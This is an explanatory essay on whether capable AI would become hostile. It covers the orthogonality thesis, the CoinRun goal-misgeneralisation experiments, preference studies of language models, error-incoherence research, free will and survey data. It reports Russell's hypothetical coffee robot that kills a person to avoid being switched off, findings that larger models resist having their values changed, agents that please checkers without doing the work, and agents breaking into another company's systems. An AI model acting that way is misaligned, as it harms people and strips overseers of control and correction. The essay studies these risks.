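Researchers who warn of an AI takeover rarely claim that intelligence itself makes a machine hostile. Many start from the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal (what it pursues for its own sake). One of his examples is a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on an island.

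Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. It doesn't include wisdom about which ends are worth pursuing. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning how to satisfy it, for example by booking painful dental work for Tuesdays.

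The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. He meant that people can use reasoning to work out how to get what they want, but reasoning can't make them want it. Suppose two people see rain through a window. One takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry. The other, a gardener who has waited weeks for rain, runs outside without one. They have the same belief about the weather but act differently because they want different things.

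Some philosophers think Hume was wrong, and that certain beliefs, such as the belief that an act is cruel, can motivate a person without any separate desire. Bostrom's thesis could still be true if they are right, because a very intelligent machine might never form such beliefs, or might have desires strong enough to override them.

### A chess program with its goal reversed

Suppose a simple chess program looks one move ahead and scores the three positions it could reach as +3, 0 and −5. Its rule is to pick the highest score, so it plays the first move. A programmer then reverses the sign of every score. The scores are now −3, 0 and +5, and the program plays the third move, which it had rated worst.

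The program is exactly as capable as before. It considers the same moves and calculates the same positions at the same speed, but now it plays to lose. (A program that looks further ahead also has to predict its opponent's replies, so the programmer would need to take more care, but the search would still work just as well.)

Reversing the chess program's goal is easy because its programmers wrote the scoring rule as a separate piece of code. In a trained neural network, knowledge, skills and anything that works as a goal are spread over the same billions of numbers, and nobody knows which of them to reverse. Developers can try to change what the network pursues by training it further, but this may change its abilities too. The chess program shows that a system's goal can be changed without changing its ability, but not how easily this can be done in the systems that people now build.

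Bostrom wrote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. He also made a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### What the thesis leaves open

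The possibility of a brilliant machine with a terrible goal doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. A manufacturer could build a car that turns left when the driver steers right, but the number of such cars on the road depends on how manufacturers design and test them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the claim about possibility and then use it as if it were a claim about likelihood, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the argument warrants.

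If the thesis is right, a machine won't necessarily become hostile or kind as it becomes smarter. Predicting its likely goals requires looking at how developers make it.

Bostrom did address likelihood when he claimed that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This was a reasonable guess in 2012, but in one respect it now looks weaker, because the most capable systems since then have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and can describe human values in detail. That doesn't show that they act on those values, since a con artist also knows what his victims care about.

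### Would a cleverer machine see that cruelty is wrong?

Bostrom argues that a machine could be a brilliant planner and still lack whatever it takes to understand moral facts, even if such facts exist and anyone who fully understood them would act on them. He is replying to some people's hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that harming people is wrong and stop doing it.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives a more practical version of the hope. He agrees with Hume that reason doesn't supply moral goals. But he argues that people who depend on how others treat them have to persuade others to treat them well, and "only my interests count" persuades nobody, because anyone else can say the same. Reasoning with other people therefore pushes us toward rules that apply to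 everyone.

This might work for machines that need our cooperation. It offers less protection in the case people fear most, a machine so powerful that it no longer depends on anyone's goodwill. A machine could also argue for impartial rules without following them, as people sometimes do.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the orthogonality thesis is used to argue that AI could lead to human extinction. They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that the conclusion doesn't follow because "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In their view, a machine would need general intelligence to escape all human control, and this includes the ability to step back from a problem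 and reconsider what it is doing. They find the second premise plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end.

The objection succeeds against the idea of a machine that outwits everybody on every subject but can't ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. But a machine could ask that question and still keep its goal, just as a mother can understand that evolution gave her the love she feels for her children and love them no less. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, raised a related puzzle in his conversation with Pinker. An agent that changes its goals can expect to fail at its present ones, so it is hard to see why it would choose to change them. Russell added that people's goals do change as they grow up, so the puzzle doesn't prove that a reflective machine would keep its original goals.

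Müller and Cannon also accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny that superintelligence would be the cause, but such damage is much of what worries people about AI.

### Is the drive to dominate a product of evolution?

Pinker doesn't think that greater intelligence would make machines want power. In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), he compares the fear of a robot takeover to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will swoop down and carry off our cattle. He argues that human reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and gather resources because it evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, and that a designed system need not have that desire.

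Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They pointed out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while male elephants fight over mates. Orangutans are also intelligent and mostly live alone. They concluded that the pursuit of dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

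These examples show that intelligence doesn't always come with a desire to dominate, although a few species can't establish how the two are related in general. Russell largely accepts this, but he argued in the online exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that a machine could be dangerous without any such desire. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person first. If pressing the button doesn't reduce its reward, then even a tiny chance of being switched off makes pressing it the best plan, because a robot that is off can't deliver coffee. This is a case of instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different goals have reason to use the same means.

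Zador replied that killing is the best plan only because Russell left out everything that would make it a bad one, such as the chance that people might retaliate or send other robots to protect themselves. LeCun argued that nobody competent would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, any more than a car maker would leave out the brakes. He added that the robot would have no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee, that its owners could correct its objective if it misbehaved, and that a second machine built to stop it would always win, given similar computing resources.

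Russell's example shows that a harmful act can be the best means to a harmless goal, even without hatred. It doesn't show how often this would happen outside a toy model. LeCun's point about the delivered coffee is right, but it applies less to a machine that has to run a factory or manage investments for years. His claim about the second machine depends on specialised machines always beating general ones, which he asserted but didn't defend.

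LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. But Facebook also noticed the problem and changed the objective, as LeCun expected people to do. The example supports both men, but leaves open whether people would get the chance to correct a much more capable system.

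Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated much of the exchange, thought the dispute was about whether people can make a machine's objectives match their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell was not. If failure would kill everyone alive, roughly 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance of it means about 8 million expected deaths. Bengio also worried that one power-hungry person might release a dangerous system no matter how good everyone else's safeguards were.

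Pinker also objects to stories in which a machine told to make paper clips turns the whole world into them. He says a machine clever enough to do this would also be clever enough to understand what people meant. This is a good objection to stories about misunderstandings, and today's language models usually grasp what a request means. But a machine can understand a request without having any motive to carry it out as intended, as Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something allows.

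In 2019, both sides mostly discussed machines whose objectives someone had written down. LeCun expected AI to be easier to control than people because engineers could modify its objective directly. That is true of the chess program but much less true of a language model. In April 2026, Bengio told the World Economic Forum that AI systems have goals "that we did not put in". He compared training one to raising a tiger cub, whose owner chooses its experiences but can't be sure what kind of adult it will become.

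### Where a trained system's goals come from

Language models did not evolve by natural selection, but they learn from text written by people, who did. To predict that text, a model has to learn how people act out of ambition, jealousy and revenge, as well as kindness and patience. Human motives can therefore influence a model through imitation. Developers then train the model on examples of the behaviour they want, such as polite and accurate answers, so that this behaviour becomes its default. But training on examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area can make a model behave badly in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

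Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring behaviour, but it doesn't necessarily give the model the goal of getting a high score. Similarly, a dog that learns to sit for biscuits may keep sitting after the biscuits run out. The model may acquire the goal its developers intended, another goal that produced the same score, or a collection of habits with no single goal behind them.

Instructions also give a model temporary goals. One user can ask an agent to find a cheap flight, and another can give the same model the opposite task a minute later. The agent's training mostly determines how single-mindedly it pursues the flight and whether it would break a rule to get it.

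Companies also have a commercial reason to make their systems more goal-directed. Customers will pay for an agent that books the flight even if the first website crashes. Developers therefore train models to keep an outcome in view while trying different ways to reach it, which is close to the definition of having a goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model doesn't start out as an optimiser and has to be trained to act like one. So more capable systems may well have stronger goals, but largely because people want agents that can finish a job.

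Bengio thinks developers could choose to build AI without goals of its own. According to Fortune (2026), his organisation LawZero is working on a "Scientist AI" that would have no such goals and would give truthful answers about the world. He says he is very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals. Success would be strong evidence that an intelligent system can be useful without goals of its own, although companies might still prefer to sell agents.

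### The agent that ran past the coin

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its developers reward exactly what they want. The classic demonstration used CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

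In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco and colleagues, 2021), researchers trained agents on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got through the levels well, but they often ran past the coin to the end.

Two different goals had produced the same behaviour during training, so the reward could not tell them apart:

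| | An agent that seeks the coin | An agent that seeks the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels (coin at the end) | Collects the coin, reward 10 | Collects the coin, reward 10 |
| Test levels (coin elsewhere) | Collects the coin, reward 10 | Reaches the end, no reward unless it happens to touch the coin |

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but it pursues a different goal from the one the developers intended. The vacuum cleaner that tips out its own dust is a different case, because its makers gave it a faulty reward. In CoinRun the reward was right, but the training levels were too similar.

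More varied training largely fixed the problem. The more often Di Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place during training, the less often the agents missed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) described a repeat of the experiment in which scattering the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent go for the coin wherever it was. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), reported success with an agent whose training levels all had the coin at the right-hand end. That agent kept learning in the new levels, but without any information about rewards there.

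The fix is easy in a game where researchers know which detail to vary. A company training a general-purpose agent has to guess which of thousands of regularities in its training tasks might not hold later. For example, an agent might learn to please the person checking its work instead of doing the work well, and nobody would notice while the checks were reliable. CoinRun shows how such a mistake can arise, but not how common it is in large language models. It also doesn't support the fear of malice, since running to the end of a level isn't hostile.

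### Do abler models have more coherent preferences?

If capability tended to bring goals with it, larger models should show more consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

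The researchers then looked for cycles in the models' preferences. A model that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no consistent ranking. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The rate was below 1% in the largest models and much higher in small ones.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility μ, a number for how much the language model favours it, and a variance σ², for how much that number fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

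*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If *x* has an average utility 1 point higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In a separate test with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

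Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less in favour of having their values changed in future. But they had a stronger dislike than smaller models of outcomes that would give AI coercive power, although a few capable models were exceptions. This is evidence against the idea that greater intelligence brings a desire to dominate, at least in the preferences that models state.

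These results warrant caution. The ten-to-one figure comes from curves fitted to many separate choices. Utility on these curves rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so a modest difference in utility can become a large ratio. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country's people when asked outright, so the answer depends on how the question is asked. The forced choice also doesn't allow "neither" or "I don't mind". If a model picks "A" whatever the options are, its choices split 50–50 across the two orders, which looks like indifference even if the model never compared the outcomes.

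A consistent ranking isn't necessarily a goal. A system that has absorbed millions of human opinions could rank a cure for malaria above a flat tyre every time without acting to bring about either. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar preferences, and they suggest that overlapping training data is the reason. They take the results to show that models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The evidence more directly shows that larger models answer more consistently, and that their answers to some questions partly predict their answers to others. Mazeika and colleagues also say that their findings don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

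### Do abler models fail more systematically?

Hägele and colleagues studied how models fail. A system that pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake, while one that is merely unreliable, or a "hot mess", should fail differently each time.

Two faulty bathroom scales illustrate how they measured the difference. One always reads 3 kg too heavy. The other reads 3 kg too heavy half the time and 3 kg too light the other half. The average squared error is 9 for both scales, but it has a different source in each:

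error = bias² + variance

The first scale's average reading is off by 3 kg, so its bias² is 9, and its variance is 0. The second scale has a variance of 9 but a bias² of 0, because its average reading is correct. Hägele and colleagues divide the variance by the total error and call the result error-incoherence, which is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. For language models, they adapted this measure to each task and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

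They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In all of them, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were still less consistent in the longer attempts, although about as many were correct.

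The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, so the larger ones seem to have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

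A larger model can be more incoherent than a small one and still have less error, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 100, with 60 from bias and 40 from variance, and a large one has an error of 20, with 5 from bias and 15 from variance. Incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, although both kinds of error fall. Inconsistent behaviour can also serve a steady goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night is always trying to break in, but a measure based on which window he tried would count most of his behaviour as variance.

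The two studies can both be right, because stating preferences is different from carrying out a long task. Someone can know where she wants to go on holiday and still get the bookings wrong. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but the models they tested are all much less capable than the best systems of autumn 2026. Averaging several answers also made the errors more consistent in their experiments, so better error correction could weaken the trend. Averaging is harder to apply to an agent in the real world, which often can't undo an action and try again.

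The tasks also had clear right answers, so what the researchers scored was close to what they wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry about settings where the two differ widely. More capable models would make fewer random errors and follow their training objective more closely, so if that objective was wrong, it would cause most of the remaining error. On this view, the most capable systems could pursue a badly chosen objective most reliably.

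## Would a machine need free will or consciousness to turn against people?

People who are relaxed about AI and people who fear it both assume that a machine would need free will or feelings before it could become dangerous. Those who are relaxed often point out that a computer only does what someone tells it to do, while those who are afraid often imagine that it will stop obeying because it has woken up or acquired a will of its own.

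The reassurance that a machine can only do what people tell it to do is older than the electronic computer. Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, offered it in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She wanted to head off exaggerated ideas about the machine, but she also warned that people who first overrate an invention tend to undervalue it later. In the same note she worked through the operations the engine would need to calculate a series called the Bernoulli numbers, so she knew how detailed its instructions had to be.

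Turing (1950) thought Lovelace's remark was reasonable for the machine she knew, but he denied that it settled what later machines could do. He answered the claim that a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. A person can know a program without knowing everything that follows from it. Anyone who can define a prime number can write a program to find the ten-thousandth one, but hardly anyone could say beforehand that it is 104,729. Turing also wrote a short program for the computer at Manchester that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another number. He defied anyone to predict the next result from the earlier ones.

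Turing expected critics to say that a machine's surprises reflect no credit on the machine. They may be right, but an unforeseen result can do damage regardless of who gets the credit. He also described a machine that learns from reward and punishment signals, and pointed out that his definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". Reinforcement learning today does not presuppose feelings either.

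### Wiener and Samuel

The same argument took place in the journal *Science* ten years later, this time about a machine that had actually learned. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) urged readers to reject the idea that a machine can produce only what people put into it.

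His main example was the game of checkers. A simple program gives each possible move a score, such as

score = *w*₁ × (pieces gained) + *w*₂ × (mobility gained)

and plays the move with the highest score. Suppose the programmer sets *w*₁ to 5 and *w*₂ to 1. A move that wins a piece but costs 3 units of mobility scores 2, and a quiet move that gains 1 unit of mobility scores 1, so the program takes the piece. A learning program also goes back over finished games and looks for the weights that best fit the games it won. If it arrives at 3 and 2, the capture now scores −3 and the quiet move scores 2, so it plays the quiet move. The programmer wrote the formula and the learning rule, but never chose that move or those weights. According to Wiener, programs of this kind could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play.

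Wiener worried most about speed. People may be able to understand anything a machine does, given enough time, but a machine that acts too fast to follow may finish before they know they should turn it off. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules of the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He concluded that anyone using such machines had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

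Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned, replied in *Science* that September. A machine "does not possess a will", he wrote, and apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Newspapers covered both men, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* reproduces one headline calling thinking machines evil and another reporting that IBM experts deny they are a threat.

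Samuel was right that there is no magic in a learning program. His program got its aim of winning from him, and no amount of practice would have changed that aim. But "put in" can refer to the causes of a machine's behaviour or to the behaviour itself. Samuel put in the causes of every move his program made without putting in the moves themselves, so he could lose to it, just as a father can lose to the daughter he taught to play chess.

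The reassurance has weakened since then because developers now specify much less of a system's behaviour directly. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was always following a learning rule that researchers had written. By Samuel's standard, the researchers had put that behaviour in, although they had wanted the agent to collect the coin. A language model's behaviour also depends on text by millions of people other than its developers. Everything a model does still comes from its program and its data, but this no longer means that it does what its developers intend.

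Wiener's argument also has a weak point, because it doesn't show that intelligence would give a machine wishes that differ from its master's. He compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of duller Roman masters, and said that complete obedience and complete intelligence "do not go together". But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anybody bought him, so the comparison only shows what intelligence can do for a servant whose wishes already differ from his master's.

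Wiener and Samuel were closer on the question of will than their exchange suggests. Wiener never claims in his article that machines have a will. In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) approvingly quoted its claim that the danger of machines lies in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than in an independent will, though he still called Wiener's later worries "almost paranoid". Asked in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, Wiener said that they might, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Both men blamed people for the danger, but they disagreed about whether people would stay in control.

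### What free will might require

Samuel also wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. Many philosophers would reject both views.

Suppose a woman decides to cook instead of ordering a pizza. Determinism is the claim that the earlier state of the world, together with the laws of nature, fixed what she would decide. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) say that if this is true, she did not choose freely. They also believe that people sometimes choose freely, so they conclude that determinism is false. Compatibilists say she can be free even if determinism is true. She wanted to save money, nobody forced her, and she would have ordered the pizza if the fridge had been empty. Sceptics think that nobody has the sort of free will that would make them truly deserve blame or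 praise. Nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that shape their decisions, and adding randomness to those decisions wouldn't give anyone control over them.

Samuel's dilemma makes sense to a libertarian, who thinks a mechanical will is not a will. A compatibilist can accept that people are mechanical and still say that they have wills. Burck described computers in a similar way in his 1964 *Fortune* article, without discussing free will. He said that a program lets a computer "make choices" and that the computer's conclusions follow logically from the program and the data.

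Libertarians about free will have little reason to think today's AI has it. A computer that runs the same program on the same input, with the same random numbers, should produce the same output. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but randomness alone doesn't give them free will, any more than it gives a roulette wheel free will. Sceptics don't credit either AI or people with free will. Compatibilism is the only one of these views on which some AI systems might plausibly have free will already.

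### Would an AI agent qualify?

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List sets three conditions for free will. Intentional agency means acting on something like goals and beliefs, rather than by reflex or accident. Alternative possibilities means having more than one course of action open. Causal control means the system's own intentions bring about what it does, rather than chance or somebody else's force. Building on Dennett's intentional stance, List argues that a system has free will "in a pragmatic and diagnostically useful sense" if people have to describe it in these terms to make sense of its behaviour.

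The table applies the conditions to three machines.

| | Intentional agency | Alternative possibilities | Causal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. "Below 19 °C, switch on the heating" predicts everything it does | No. Each temperature has one response | Its state switches the heating on, but it has no intention to do so |
| Chess program | Yes, within the game. "It wants to win" predicts its moves well | Arguably. It compares dozens of legal moves before playing one | Yes. Its evaluation of the moves decides which one it plays |
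| AI agent booking a flight | Yes, if it keeps pursuing the booking when something goes wrong | Arguably. It can try another website, ask the user or give up | Probably, if the plan it writes really guides what it does next |

The middle column, on whether the system could have done otherwise, is the hardest to judge. A chess program with fixed settings will play the same move every time it meets the same position, so a libertarian about free will would say that it had no alternative. A compatibilist would say that it had one, because it compares several moves and would have played another if that one had scored higher. The last column, on whether the system's intentions control its actions, is uncertain because an AI agent may write down a sensible plan and then act on something else, just as a man who says he took a job for the challenge may have taken it for the money.

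Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher in Finland, argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) that some agents built on language models already have what he calls "functional free will". These agents combine a language model with memory, planning and a way to act. They set themselves goals, turn the goals into plans, and adjust the plans to what happens. One of his two cases is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*. The other is Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains that, for Martela, having alternatives requires something like deliberation and foresight, which give the agent several real options. It doesn't require an escape from cause and effect. According to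 The Debrief, he thinks we need to assume that the latest agents have free will if we want to understand them and predict what they will do.

Critics can object that the result of this test depends partly on what the observer knows. An engineer who could trace every calculation inside Voyager would not need to assume that it has free will. Martela could answer that a neuroscientist with perfect knowledge of a brain wouldn't need to assume free will either, and that nobody has such knowledge of a brain or a large language model. That reply is fair, but it means a machine could gain or lose free will as people learned more about it, which few people would accept about themselves. People are also inclined to see minds in gadgets they can't predict, so feeling that we need to assume free will isn't enough to show that a machine has it.

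Another objection is that an AI agent's goals come from people. Voyager chooses its next task, but it does so to serve a goal its developers gave it, which is to discover as many different things as it can. People don't choose all their goals from scratch either. Still, a user can give an AI agent the opposite goal by typing a new sentence, while changing what a person cares about usually takes years, if it's possible at all.

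Martela invented the drones, so they add little evidence. They can illustrate what it would mean to meet the conditions, but they don't show that any real drone meets them.

Even if Martela is right, the result is less alarming than it sounds, because functional free will consists of abilities that engineers already build into agents, such as planning, comparing options and acting on the outcome. These abilities don't include a wish to rebel. The full title of the Aalto press release says that "we need to give it a moral compass", so free will as Martela understands it doesn't come with good or bad aims.

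### How a machine could do without either

The argument that danger requires neither free will nor experience has four steps:

1. A system pursues an outcome if it takes in how things stand, selects actions that lead toward the outcome, and selects others when something gets in the way.
2. A system can do all of this by calculation, without feeling anything and without any freedom from cause and effect.
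3. Some outcomes harm people, and so do some ways of reaching harmless outcomes.
4. A system can therefore pursue a harmful outcome, or harm people on the way to a harmless one, without experience or libertarian free will.

The chess program supports the second step, since it gets around an opponent's defences by arithmetic. But it does what its programmers intended, and the fear is about machines that go against their makers. The CoinRun agent reliably pursued something that nobody had wanted it to pursue, although its network was small and simple and hardly anyone would call it conscious. Its goal happened to be harmless, but if a harmful outcome had coincided with the reward in the training levels, the agent could have learned to seek that instead.

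A machine can pursue a target without feeling anything. When a pilot turns to evade a heat-seeking missile, the missile turns too. Some philosophers would say that an unfeeling machine has no goals because nothing matters to it. They may be using the word "goal" more accurately than engineers do, but the pilot would still have reason to keep evading the missile.

A machine might need free will to be dangerous if free will is understood in the compatibilist sense. Martela uses "functional free will" to mean planning and choosing between options, which an agent that could get around people's attempts to stop it would very probably be able to do. This is no reason to put off worrying until machines have free will, because on this account they would acquire it along with the ability to carry out long tasks.

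A better objection is that very high capability might require consciousness. If nothing could outwit humanity without having experiences, then every machine able to take over would be conscious, and the fourth step would fail for the machines that people fear most. Nobody can rule this out, because there is no agreed theory of consciousness or of which systems have it. But machines have already overtaken people at some tasks, such as chess, and in every case so far engineers could explain how to build the machine without mentioning experience. Even if consciousness did prove unavoidable above some level of ability, people could still judge the danger by what the machine could do and what it was trying to bring about.

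Hostile intent is the hardest case because the phrase suggests hatred, and a system without experience can't feel hatred as people do. But such a system can still aim at harm, just as the chess program with its scores reversed aimed to lose. A drone whose scoring rule counted injuries as points would go out of its way to injure people even if it gained nothing else by doing so, which meets the definition of hostile intent used here. It would feel no anger, but that wouldn't make the injuries less serious, and it wouldn't stop as an angry person might after calming down.

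A machine could also have consciousness and free will without wanting to harm people. Humans are conscious and, unless sceptics about free will are right, have free will, yet very few want to harm humanity. A conscious machine with free will might be kind, bored or interested only in number theory. Free will would allow it to choose to do harm, but also to abandon a harmful goal. Consciousness could make harm more or less likely. A machine that suffered would have a motive to resist its treatment, like Frankenstein's creature, but a machine that knew what pain was like might be more reluctant to cause it. To predict how a conscious machine would act, people would need to know what it felt and valued, which they could not infer just from knowing that it was conscious.

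### Whom to blame

Free will matters much more to blame than to danger. People usually blame someone only if he knew what he was doing, could have acted otherwise and could tell that it was wrong. If a tree falls on a car, the driver may want to know whether the council should have felled it, but she won't resent the tree as she would resent a neighbour who cut it down to crush her car.

In Samuel's view, a machine's intentions belong to its programmer, which makes the programmer responsible for what it does. In 1981 he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Legal decisions have so far tended to support his view. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

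If an AI agent had functional free will, it would be harder to decide who is to blame for the harm it causes, but its developers and users wouldn't automatically be excused. Blame expresses resentment that people think someone deserves, discourages others from doing the same, and settles who pays for the damage. An AI agent has no money of its own, and a machine that feels nothing can't suffer a punishment, although developers can retrain it. A company that could shift responsibility onto its software would have less reason to test it properly. So there is a good case for holding developers and users responsible even if philosophers decide that the agent made a free choice.

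Protecting people from harm doesn't depend on blaming whoever causes it. Sceptics about free will don't think a violent man ultimately deserves to suffer for what he did, but they would still keep him away from his victims, just as a doctor isolates a blameless patient with a dangerous infection. People can restrict or switch off a dangerous machine for the same reason, without settling whether it had a choice.

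### What people believe about will and feeling in machines

Most Americans think a machine with feelings would be more dangerous than one without them. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things or feels pleasure and pain. Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Only about half of each group rated this statement, so the figures have a margin of error of roughly 5 or 6 points.

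People can agree that subjective experience would make AI more dangerous without thinking it is necessary for danger. Respondents may have had sensible reasons for agreeing, such as expecting a suffering machine to fight back or expecting other people to object to switching it off. The result also fits the experiments in which people found feeling machines more unnerving. Dreksler and colleagues found no consensus in either group on whether AI with subjective experience would behave more morally toward humanity, as one might expect if nobody knows what such a machine would feel.

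Few people think AI is already conscious. The table gives the median probabilities that respondents assigned to AI systems having subjective experience by each date.

| | By 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% |
| US public | 5% | 30% | 60% |

The two groups differed more over what a machine could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought that AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that a majority of researchers thought required it. People who share the public's view will tend to expect consciousness and high ability to arrive together, and may then fear the consciousness when the ability is what matters. Both groups were also unsure whether people could tell if an AI system had subjective experience, with a median estimate of 60% that they could. Waiting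 until machines are conscious to start worrying would therefore require a test for consciousness that does not exist.

Many people still accept Lovelace's reassurance. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They published the results in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison report.

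| Statement about generative AI systems | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can only do what humans tell them to do | 41.5% | 25.2% | 33.3% |
| They can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22.3% | 25.0% | 52.8% |
| They can distinguish right from wrong | 20.2% | 24.1% | 55.6% |
| They should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions | 65.3% | 23.5% | 11.3% |

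Respondents were split on the first statement, and its wording may have contributed. A respondent could agree because a chatbot waits for a prompt, or disagree because its answers are often not what anyone asked for. Before answering, respondents also read that some AI technologies can work without human supervision, which may have led a few to disagree. They answered nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, so the results might be different now.

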